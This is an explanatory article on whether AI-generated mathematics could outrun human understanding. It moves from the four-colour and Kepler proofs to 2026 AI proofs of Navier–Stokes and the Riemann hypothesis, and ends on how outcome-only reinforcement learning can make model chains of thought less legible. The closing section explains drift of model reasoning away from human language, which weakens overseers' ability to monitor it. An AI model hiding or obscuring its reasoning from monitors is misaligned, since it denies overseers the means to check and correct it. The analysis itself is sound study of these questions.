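# Could scientific research become unintelligible to humans as AI systems produce it, and how would results still be checked?

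## What is the difference between checking a result and understanding it?

Mathematicians and scientists normally publish their results in a form that other specialists can read, question and build on. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce some results, above all in mathematics, that experts accept as correct but struggle to read. The most famous case concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. He released about 17 million lines of computer code, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes as too much for any human to digest. A day later the communities that maintain the checking software declared the proof correct. Mint's *Two separate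 maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said he was presenting the argument before "having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

A result is intelligible when a trained person can follow why it holds, explain it and use the idea elsewhere. Verification is any procedure that gives good grounds for believing a result, whether or not the checker understands it. If research drifted away from language and notation that people understand, they might still be able to verify its results, so it matters a great deal how far verification can work without understanding. This question predates language models. Mathematicians have argued about it since the 1970s, when two of them used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which concerns the colouring of maps.

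### Four properties of a result

Someone can confirm with a calculator that the first thousand odd numbers, 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 1999, add up to 1,000,000 without learning why the total is a perfect square. A general proof may not help either. The usual one starts from 1 = 1² and shows that if the first n odd numbers add up to n², adding the next one gives n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². A pupil can check every line of this proof and still not understand why the totals are squares.

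A picture can show why the first n odd numbers add up to n². If n² counters are laid out in a square, making the next larger square takes n more counters along one side, n along an adjacent side and one for the corner. That is 2n + 1, the next odd number. Anyone who understands this can apply the same idea to cubes. Starting with one block, adding a layer around three adjoining faces to make each larger cube takes 7 blocks, then 19, then 37, so 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 must equal 4³, or 64. Understanding the picture is still different from being able to teach it, which requires putting it in a form that another person can follow. Someone might have the picture clearly in mind and fail to explain it by telephone to a person with no counters or pencil.

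A result can be correct although nobody has checked it. People can check it without understanding it, and understand it without being able to teach it. These four properties don't always come in that order, since people also believe they understand arguments that nobody has properly checked, and sometimes those arguments are wrong. In late November 2026 there were two claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. Machines had checked Alpöge's but no human had absorbed it, while mathematicians were still working through a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reported.

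### How results ordinarily earn trust

Most mathematicians write natural-language proofs, which use ordinary prose and symbols and leave routine steps to the reader. Colleagues read the proof, and a journal sends it to referees, specialists who look for gaps and advise the editor. In the experimental sciences, another group may replicate a result by repeating the measurement, much as mathematicians independently redo a long calculation. Outside their own specialty, researchers rely on other experts, and they decide whether to use a theorem by looking at who proved it and who vouches for it.

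Expert review of proofs works less well than an outsider might suppose. Some fields have fewer than a dozen active researchers, and specialists in one area often can't follow even the abstracts of another, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*. Superinteressante's *Como o Claude Code formalizou o Último Teorema de Fermat* describes proofs that appear in obscure journals and find few readers, so their status stays uncertain and the work that depends on them is held back. In 2020 even Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal winner, asked for a machine check of one of his theorems because, in Spektrum's account, nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for the argument. The check succeeded after half a year.

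Scholze asked for a formal proof, which is written in a language so exact that a program can check every step. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) defines it as a proof in which every logical inference has been checked back to the axioms of mathematics. People write such proofs in a proof assistant, software that accepts or rejects each step. Alpöge used one called Lean. A formal version can be far longer than the original proof. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages, and the version that Claude produced in 2026 runs to 13 million lines of Lean, as TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports. Specialists had read and used Wiles's argument for some thirty years before a machine checked all of it, the reverse of the Riemann case.

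### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the English counties and noticed that four colours were enough to keep neighbours distinct. He wondered whether that held for every map. Alfred Kempe, a barrister, published a proof in 1879. It was a short argument in plain prose that anyone could read, but it was wrong, and 11 years passed before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Heawood was at first reluctant to report it, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), partly because Kempe's approach was so elegant.

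The proof that eventually worked follows Kempe's plan. If some map needs five colours, there is a smallest such map, which can be drawn as a graph with a point for each country and a line between any two countries that share a border. The proof needs a list of small pieces of graph, called configurations, with two properties. The list must be unavoidable, which means that every graph of this kind contains at least one of its configurations. Each configuration must also be reducible, which means that it cannot occur in a smallest five-colour map, because a four-colouring of some smaller map would extend to the whole map, if necessary after swapping some colours. The smallest five-colour map would then have to contain a configuration that it cannot contain, so no such map exists. Kempe's list had four configurations, and his proof failed when he tried to reduce the last one, a country with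 five neighbours.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, completed a list that works. A person can follow how they made it unavoidable. Give each point with k neighbours a charge of 6 − k. One can assume that all the regions of the graph are triangles, in which case a graph with V points has 3V − 6 lines; each line has two ends, so the charges add up to 6V − 2(3V − 6) = 12. Kempe's valid cases rule out points with fewer than five neighbours, so only the points with exactly five start out positive. Let each of these hand 1/5 of a unit to every neighbour that has seven or more neighbours of its own. The total is still 12, so some point must still be positive, and there are few ways for that to happen:

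- A point with five neighbours stays positive only if at least one of those neighbours has five or six neighbours itself.
- A point with six starts at zero and receives nothing.
- A point with seven starts at −1, so it needs gifts from six of its seven neighbours, and two of those six must be next to each other.
- A point with eight or more can never collect enough.

Every such graph therefore contains either two adjacent points of degree five or a point of degree five next to one of degree six. This is a complete argument that philosophers would soon call surveyable, meaning that a person can check it from start to finish. But neither configuration is reducible, so Appel and Haken needed a far more elaborate way of moving charge about. They revised it some 500 times and worked it out by hand over about 10,000 neighbourhoods, and they ended up with 1,482 configurations.

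Nobody could follow the proof that those 1,482 configurations are reducible. For each one, the computer had to run through the colourings of the surrounding ring of countries and show that each could be dealt with. For a ring of 14 countries, the number of cases reaches about 20 million, according to *Formal Proof* by Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist who later returned to the problem. The whole project took 1,200 hours of computer time. Appel and Haken estimated that a person could check the movement of charge in a couple of months, but thought it virtually impossible to check the reductions by hand. Their referees went through the movement of charge using Appel and Haken's notes and checked the reductions with an independent program.

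Not everyone thought this was enough. In *Proofs Versus Experiments*, Secco and Pereira (2017) retell Appel's story of a 1977 talk at Berkeley, where listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, and those under forty felt the same about a proof with 700 pages of hand calculation.

### Tymoczko's objection

In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the proof of the four-colour theorem had brought experiment into mathematics. As Secco and Pereira reconstruct his argument, a proof traditionally has three features: it is convincing, surveyable and, in principle, formalisable. The four-colour proof is convincing and formalisable, but nobody can survey it, because no one could carry out the calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians believe those calculations because they believe that the machine worked, and that belief rests on evidence about machines.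 Tymoczko concluded that the theorem was the first mathematical proposition that people knew a posteriori, that is, partly from experience. Mathematicians would have to either change what they meant by "proof" or deny that the theorem had been proved.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the verification of a proof. An argument doesn't become a different kind of thing because a reader can't follow it, whether it comes from a better mathematician or a computer. The same year, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that running a program has an empirical side, but argued that this was nothing new because calculating by hand has one too. In 2008, Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that a theorem that rests on a big computation is known only a posteriori. But he denied that this makes it doubtful, since a computer's report may deserve more trust than a person's.

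Secco and Pereira also complain that Tymoczko uses "survey" loosely, sometimes for taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes for checking it step by step. To clarify the term, they borrow O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between local surveyability, the ability to check each step, and global surveyability, the ability to see why steps of that kind suffice to prove the theorem. The four-colour proof lacks local surveyability, but a reader can have a good deal of global surveyability, since the plan (an unavoidable list of reducible configurations) fits in a paragraph.

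Teller seems right about what a proof is, but Tymoczko's worry still matters in practice, because people who can't survey a proof need to know what kinds of error their substitute for surveying might miss. A computation that covers every case also has a different standing from one that checks only a sample. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, illustrated this with the Riemann hypothesis, which then had extensive numerical evidence in its favour that nobody accepted as a proof.

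Running the same program again guards against a hardware fault, but Gonthier observes that the programmer is a likelier source of error, and a second run repeats the programmer's mistake. A simpler proof of the four-colour theorem in the mid-1990s cut the number of configurations to 633, but it still combined text that people could check with code that they could not. In 2000 Gonthier set out to prove formally that part of this code was correct. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether he had correctly stated what the code was supposed to do. The only solution he saw was to formalise the entire theorem, text and code together, which he completed in 2005 in a proof assistant called Coq.

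The formal proof settled whether the result could be trusted about as well as anything could, but trusting a result is different from understanding it. Robin Thomas, who worked on the simpler proof, wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result was "not yet fully understood". The formal proof did give Gonthier some insight. Spelling out every step led him to what he believed was a new combinatorial definition of planarity, and he came to think of formalisation as a tool that forces people to understand why a proof works. In March 2026 six researchers posted another computer proof, with 8,202 configurations. Quanta Magazine reports that it yields a much faster way of colouring, in about n log n steps for a graph of n points where the older method took n², and that it reveals structure in planar graphs that nobody had noticed. One of the six, Carsten Thomassen, still wants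 a proof without a computer, which nobody has found in the half century since 1976.

### Spheres, triples and groups

The Kepler conjecture, from 1611, holds that no packing of equal balls fills a larger share of space than a pyramid of stacked oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998 with a long text and a large body of computer calculation. A panel of twelve referees spent four years on the proof and declared themselves 99 per cent certain, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla*. They had checked many individual assertions and found them essentially right, but they couldn't check every step. The full proof came out only in 2006, without their complete certification.

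Hales had by then decided not to rely on the referees, and in January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof. An international team finished it in August 2014. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) describes the result. The team did most of the work in HOL Light, a proof assistant whose kernel (the part that accepts or rejects each proof) is a few hundred lines of code. The most computationally demanding component, a set of nearly a thousand inequalities, takes about 5,000 hours of processor time to verify.

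The team corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. The most significant was in the "main estimate", the technically hardest part of the original text, which had already been through four years of refereeing. The error did not invalidate the theorem, so the referees' judgement that the proof was essentially correct holds up rather well. They were also justified in not certifying the details. To make formalisation feasible, Hales rewrote the argument around a different way of cutting up space. The computer check therefore secures the theorem, but as Hales and colleagues state, it covers only the new proof, and nobody can say that the 1998 proof is free of error.

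A proof from 2016 goes further, because it has hardly any text to read. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proves that the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, … cannot be divided into two parts so that neither part contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The method turns the problem into logic by making each number a variable, which is true if the number goes into the first part and false if it goes into the second. Each triple adds the requirement that its three variables must not all agree. The proof only has to show that no assignment meets all these requirements up to some finite point. One program splits the problem into a great many cases and another shows that each is impossible, which took about two days on 800 processor cores.

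The resulting proof fills almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues thought the wide interest in the problem called for a formal proof, so they wrote out the computer's reasoning in a standard format, verified it, and published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can rebuild the whole proof. Trust in the result rests on that check. No one was ever going to read the proof, and it is hard to say what a reader would gain. The method is clear and the theorem can be stated in one sentence, but the proof offers little explanation of why the division is impossible beyond the fact that every way of trying it fails.

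The gap between checking a result and understanding it can arise without a computer. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which describe symmetry, somewhat as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The classification of finite simple groups states that each one is cyclic, alternating, of a kind called Lie type, or one of 26 exceptions. Its proof takes up tens of thousands of pages in several hundred journal articles by about 100 authors, mostly published between 1955 and 2004. A specialist can read any given article, but it is hard to grasp the whole proof and to know that the articles together cover every case.

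Group theorists thought they had completed the classification in the 1980s, but it later emerged that the work on "quasithin" groups had never been finished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two books totaling about 1,300 pages. Daniel Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had meanwhile started a second-generation proof that sets out the argument again from the start in one series, which has reached ten volumes and is still going. Trust in the classification has rested on experts relying on one another and being willing to go back and make repairs. That is a weaker assurance than the Kepler conjecture now has, but specialists understand the pieces, and the new series is meant to make the whole proof teachable.

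### A proof that its author could not pass on

Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted his claimed proof of the abc conjecture on his website in 2012. The conjecture concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. It compares c with r, the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are 2 and 3, so r is 6 and c is larger than r. The conjecture is that c is rarely much larger than r. More precisely, for any exponent greater than 1, even 1.001, only finitely many triples have c larger than r raised to that exponent.

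Mochizuki's proof runs to about 600 pages by one count and 1,000 by another, and computers played no part in the trouble that followed. It uses inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which he had spent two decades developing alone. Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern* describes its unusual style, with pages of cryptic definitions followed by very short proofs stating that the claim follows from the definitions. Mochizuki also declined to travel abroad to explain his work. *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020) recounts that many mathematicians at first assumed, because of his reputation, that the proof was sound and that they needed to catch up, but that workshops in 2015 and 2016 brought no understanding.

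In 2018 Scholze and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto to discuss the proof with Mochizuki, and came away convinced that it had a gap nobody could repair. Mochizuki answered that they were treating distinct objects as identical and had not understood his work. A journal whose editor-in-chief was Mochizuki published the proof in 2021; its editors said he had taken no part in the decision. According to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, most of the field still regards the conjecture as open, and the dispute is stuck. Benjamin Collas, a mathematician in Kyoto, is organising an international research year for 2027 and 2028 to get people working together again, partly on approaches that avoid the disputed theory.

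The Kepler referees could not check every step, but they and Hales agreed on what a step was and what would count as a mistake, so a machine could finish the checking. Mochizuki and his critics, however, disagree about whether a particular step counts as a step at all. A formal proof could in principle settle that, if someone could first write the definitions precisely enough. A small group around Mochizuki says it understands the theory, but this is poor evidence for outsiders as long as the group can't teach it to other competent people, because outsiders can't easily tell a shared insight from a shared mistake.

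### Three reasons why a proof can be hard

"Nobody could follow it" can mean several things in these cases. Sometimes the proof is too long. A trained person could follow any single step of the 200-terabyte proof, but there are far too many to get through. Sometimes the author has explained the proof badly, by leaving out the plan, defining things in an unhelpful order or scattering the argument over hundreds of papers. And sometimes the concepts are unfamiliar, so the reader can't understand even a short, well-written page without first learning a new theory.

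An argument can be hard to understand because it is long, badly explained, or built on unfamiliar concepts, and each problem has a different remedy. Machines handle long arguments well if the steps are exact. They help much less with bad explanations, which someone who already understands the argument has to rewrite, as the group theorists are doing. Unfamiliar concepts take time and teachers to learn, however well the text is edited.

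A rough way to tell whether a text is hard because of its length, its writing or its concepts is to have an expert read one page and question the author. If the page is clear without the author's help, the problem is length. If the author's answers clear it up, the problem is the writing. If every answer introduces more ideas that need explaining, the concepts are unfamiliar. Mochizuki's readers had both of the last two problems, and because almost no one but him could have rewritten the text, they could not easily tell how much of the difficulty came from the writing.

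The test also requires an author who understands the page. Alpöge's 17 million lines are too long to read, but he also said he had not mastered the mathematics around them. In the days after the announcement, nobody could yet say whether the lines contain a short idea that someone could write out well or concepts new to human mathematicians.

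## What happened when AI systems wrote proofs that experts could not read?

About ten weeks before Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians had the same trouble with a much shorter proof. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. The manuscript is 166 pages long, not much longer than Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Specialists soon accepted the result, but several said they had learned almost nothing from it.

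### The problem, and the plan people already had

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. They treat the fluid as continuous and ignore its molecules. Write u for the velocity at each point, p for the pressure, ν for the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f for any outside force. For a fluid with a constant density of 1, the equations are

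∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f and ∇·u = 0.

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. The right side has the push of the pressure, the drag between neighbouring pieces and the outside force. The second equation means each piece keeps its volume.

The difficult term is (u·∇)u. It contains the velocity twice, so fast motion can produce faster motion. A much simpler equation, dy/dt = y² − νy, illustrates the problem. If y starts between 0 and ν, the friction term −νy outweighs y² and y decays towards zero. If y starts above ν, it becomes infinite in a finite time. With no friction and a starting value of 1, the solution is y = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Real flows are far more complicated, and since Jean Leray's work in 1934 mathematicians had wondered whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly could develop this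 sort of singularity, with speeds growing without limit.

OpenAI's proof constructs a fluid flow whose speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the flow as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. The energy can stay finite because the vortex's core shrinks as it speeds up. Energy is proportional to volume times the square of the speed, so a ball of fluid that halves its radius and doubles its speed loses half its energy.

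In this construction, the fluid starts at rest and an outside force sets it moving. Writing down a flow that blows up and calculating the force that would produce it is easy, but that force usually blows up too. The hard part is finding a flow whose enormous terms cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. Two of the four official versions of the problem allow an outside force, so the construction settles the prize question, but it leaves open what happens without one.

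People had already worked out much of this approach. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who developed it in his 2021 doctoral thesis, and his adviser, Diego Córdoba. Most of the field was looking for singularities in computer simulations and then proving that they were real. Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba instead built flows by hand from an infinite sequence of layers. Each layer is well behaved and needs only a smooth force, and the singularity appears when all the layers are combined. By 2023 they had used the method on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, but the combined force was too rough to meet the prize's conditions. The remaining step was to arrange the layers so that the total force was smooth.

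### Eighty-eight hours

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, and they decided to try the model on all the open ones. They ran many copies of it as agents, which worked on their own, used tools such as a cached copy of the internet, and sent one another messages. For the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow, some groups of agents tried to prove that solutions always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down.

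Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and found a singularity in the Euler equations without any outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler argument. Its staff used Codex, the company's programming tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started. It sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the computing cost of the solution at $6 million to $10 million.

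If a token is about three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute would need some seven centuries to read what the agents wrote. No one was going to reconstruct the discovery from that record, so anything people were to learn about it had to be in the manuscript.

Another model, GPT-6 Astra, turned the proof into Lean code and checked it in a further 17 hours. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) estimates that a person would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise the proof's 166 pages. The estimate uses a 2005 rule of thumb that formalising a page of an undergraduate textbook takes a person forty hours, and assumes that a page of research takes twenty times as long. The factor of twenty is a guess, and hours on a bank of computers are not directly comparable to hours of a person's work. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, a person would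 have needed years.

### The rival team and the dispute over credit

The rumour came from work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge. For about a year they had been pursuing Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach with help from language models. In August they proved that the Euler equations blow up under a smooth force, and they checked the proof in Lean. They planned to spend longer improving the write-up, but when they learned that word had reached OpenAI, they released three papers just before midnight on 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement.

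Buckmaster says that OpenAI offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for a competitor. He also suspects that the company, or its agents, knew more about the pair's method than it has admitted. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it, and says that it used no specific user data to solve the problem. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this unlikely. It recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler equations. Point.md's *Cei mai importanți matematicieni din lume* notes that Buckmaster's first statement did not claim that OpenAI had used the pair's drafts. The evidence he described to NPR two weeks later was circumstantial.

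Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the matter from what both sides have published. But neither side disputes that several people outside the company already knew the general method when the manuscript appeared. This matters for readability because it means the manuscript had about as well prepared an audience as an AI-written proof is likely to get.

### Why specialists accepted the proof and learned little from it

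Mathematicians accepted the result mainly because the Lean code compiled. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that on this basis there seemed to be a consensus that the result was correct. The consensus covers the theorem stated in the code, but not every line of the 166 pages. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the solution a milestone.

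The same experts harshly criticized the manuscript. James Maynard of the University of Oxford, a Fields medallist, found it very hard to extract any human understanding from it. Buckmaster called it "a terribly written paper". Gómez-Serrano said it does not indicate which parts are important and which are routine, or how its main idea connects to other problems.

He missed the guidance that a human author normally gives. In a long calculation, most of the estimates are standard ones that specialists would expect to work, and the proof succeeds because of a handful of others. A human author normally points those out, explains how they overcome the obstacle that defeated earlier attempts, and says which pages are routine. Without such remarks, a reader has to give every line the same attention and work out afterwards which ones mattered, which is possible but is a good part of the author's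 job. According to NPR, mathematicians were still untangling the text two weeks after publication.

Gómez-Serrano thought the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Buckmaster was nearly as critical of his own side's work. He called one of the three papers he and Alpöge had released "AI slop" and apologised for it. He also said the first machine-written proof Alpöge had sent him was the most horrendous he had ever read.

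### The medallists' statement

On 11 September, twenty-five Fields Medal winners, including Maynard and Terence Tao, published a joint statement on Tao's blog. According to Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* (2026), the statement was titled "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" and had twenty-seven signatories by the end of the month. The misalignment is between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematicians.

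The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be good evidence that somebody had found a new idea, according to the paraphrase of their statement in El Espectador's *La carta con la que reconocidos matemáticos advierten sobre los riesgos*. Other mathematicians then discussed the idea, simplified it and connected it to older work, until it reached the textbooks students learn from. Companies now use the same problems as benchmarks, and an AI system can supply a solution without any of this discussion following. When that happens, the solution is no longer a sign that mathematicians have gained an idea. The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, in the text quoted by Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*.

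The signatories also complain that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite the people whose work they build on. They warn that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy fertile ground for new ideas. They also point out that students learn their skills by working on problems, which becomes harder to justify when a machine can supply the answer.

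The Navier–Stokes case supports the complaint about haste fairly well, since OpenAI went from rumour to announcement in a week and the specialists' criticisms match the medallists' list. The warning about fertile ground is a forecast, based in September on only a handful of cases. According to the statement, AI could also speed up real mathematical understanding, and much will depend on the people who control the technology. OpenAI responded by setting up an independent advisory group of mathematicians, which would have no say over how fast the company pursued new results.

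### Seven hundred and twenty-two manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in a public GitHub repository, sorted into 372 families of related results. The company had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express, and nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, the company's paid service. A month earlier, a single proof that experts struggled to read had taken 10,000 agents and several million dollars to produce.

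The claims range from algebra and geometry to theoretical computer science, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the boldest. One OpenAI paper concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis implies that no zero has a real part above 1/2, and the paper claims a weaker result, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Alpöge's theorem in November implies this result, which is good evidence that the claim is true but no evidence that the paper's argument works.

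About 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the software. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem, and in some cases it covers an intermediate result instead. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. It described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

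Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two had borrowed from it. None of the three had Lean code. The company revised fourteen more manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims and spelling out hypotheses. Accounts differ on who noticed the problem. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

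Infobae still counted three withdrawals out of 722 papers on 29 November. The low figure mostly reflects how few people have read the papers, which no referee has seen. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of them to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He worries mainly about the papers that have not been checked in Lean, which are the majority. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He was not surprised that one mistake had spread to several papers. Mathematical results often depend on one another, but usually somebody has had time to test a result before anyone builds on it.

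Even finding the relevant papers took work. OpenAI's guide to the collection is about 40 pages long, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found just going through the abstracts overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts connected with his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a formal proof.

Most opinions of the writing were poor. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems on the list and tried to read the solution. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University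 of Chile noticed that the papers he had looked at were better at citing other people's work. Poor citation had been one of the medallists' complaints. The Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas thought the day of the release had begun a new era and mattered more than Navier–Stokes.

### Foreign ideas or bad writing?

The proofs may be unreadable because they rest on concepts or ways of arguing that do not suit human minds, or they may be ordinary mathematics written up badly.

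A commenter on Woit's *Slopocalypse*, a hostile blog post about the October release, suggested two possible explanations for the papers' odd style. The system may have been given bad instructions, or it may not need the elegance that people rely on because it can consider far more at once.

The evidence suggests that the Navier–Stokes proof was hard to read because it was badly written rather than because its concepts were unfamiliar. The European Mathematical Society says that the solution follows a strategy closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. OpenAI was able to describe the flow in a paragraph, with a picture, that a newspaper reader can follow. Buckmaster had spent a year on the same approach, so he should have been among the last to struggle with unfamiliar concepts, and he objected to the writing. He is hardly neutral,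 given the dispute, but Gómez-Serrano, who was not a party to it, made the same objection and thought that rewriting would help. More readable versions have since appeared.

Buckmaster and Alpöge's own papers are perhaps even better evidence. A language model used a method they knew to prove a theorem they had been working towards for months, but its proof was almost unreadable. Buckmaster says that their write-up, though hurried, has all the key ideas in the introduction. So a proof can be too hard for experts to read even when it contains nothing strange, and people can make its ideas clear with some effort.

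How the companies produced these texts also matters. In August, OpenAI published ten results from an early version of Astra. People had worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, according to the company's account, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In October, nearly every paper was the answer to a single prompt. If the same experts compared papers from both releases and found the August ones much easier to follow, that would be strong evidence that bad writing made the October papers hard to read. OpenAI seems to agree that writing is the problem, since it has promised better exposition and citations in future releases, as Business Standard reports.

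None of this can safely be generalized to all 722 manuscripts. Mathematicians expected Navier–Stokes to be solved next because people had already done so much of the work, which also made a proof along human lines likely. But several mathematicians told Scientific American that the questions behind some of the October results were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected that the model had posed the questions itself. If AI systems do have ideas foreign to humans, papers like these are a more promising place to look than a problem people had been getting closer to solving for years.

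The complaints about those papers fit both explanations, so they do not settle the matter. Lee's colleague could not understand the solution to a problem he knew well, which would happen whether the paper contained a new concept or merely left out the plan. Another commenter on Woit's post tried to follow a proof in statistical physics that replaces the usual lattice of points with something called a "Brownian regulator". The commenter could not tell whether this was a new idea, a clumsy name for an old one or a mistake.

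Outsiders cannot question the model that wrote the paper because OpenAI has not released it, and the company has published summaries of its reasoning for only ten problems. Someone therefore has to work through the paper unaided, which took specialists weeks for Navier–Stokes. Many people were willing to spend that time on a famous problem with a million-dollar prize, but far fewer are likely to spend it on a paper that even number theorists like Buzzard would pass over when looking through their own field.

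## Could research stop being written in human language and notation?

The manuscripts OpenAI released in the autumn of 2026 were hard to read, but they were written in English and ordinary mathematical notation. Research by AI systems could also move away from human language altogether. This could happen in how a system works towards a result, in what AI systems send one another while they work, or in what they or their owners publish.

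Research could drift away from human language and notation in its process, its product or its communication, and any of these can happen without the others. Mathematicians have always worked in private pictures and half-sentences before writing a paper, so a publication can be readable even if the work behind it was not. As of December 2026, there is good evidence of some drift in the process and one famous case of drift in the product, while drift in communication is still mostly conjecture.

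### Why rewarding answers does not keep reasoning readable

Most leading models write a chain of thought, text they produce while working towards an answer. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token. On a hard problem, it therefore writes down an intermediate result and uses it as input for the next step (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

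Developers improve this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a simple version of this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it described in January 2025. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the model received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between a pair of markers. Neither reward depended on the content of the text between the markers.

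Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem whose answer is 42:

- The first attempt reasons in clear English and reaches 42.
- The second switches between English and Chinese, leaves out half the words and reaches 42.
- The third reasons in clear English, makes a slip and reaches 41.
- The fourth is a muddle and reaches 40.

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.5. The training method, GRPO, subtracts this average from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, which is also 0.5. The first two attempts get +1 and the last two get −1. Training then raises the probability of every token in the first two and lowers it for every token in the last two. It therefore reinforces the muddled second attempt as much as the clear first one, and penalizes the clear third attempt as much as the muddled fourth.

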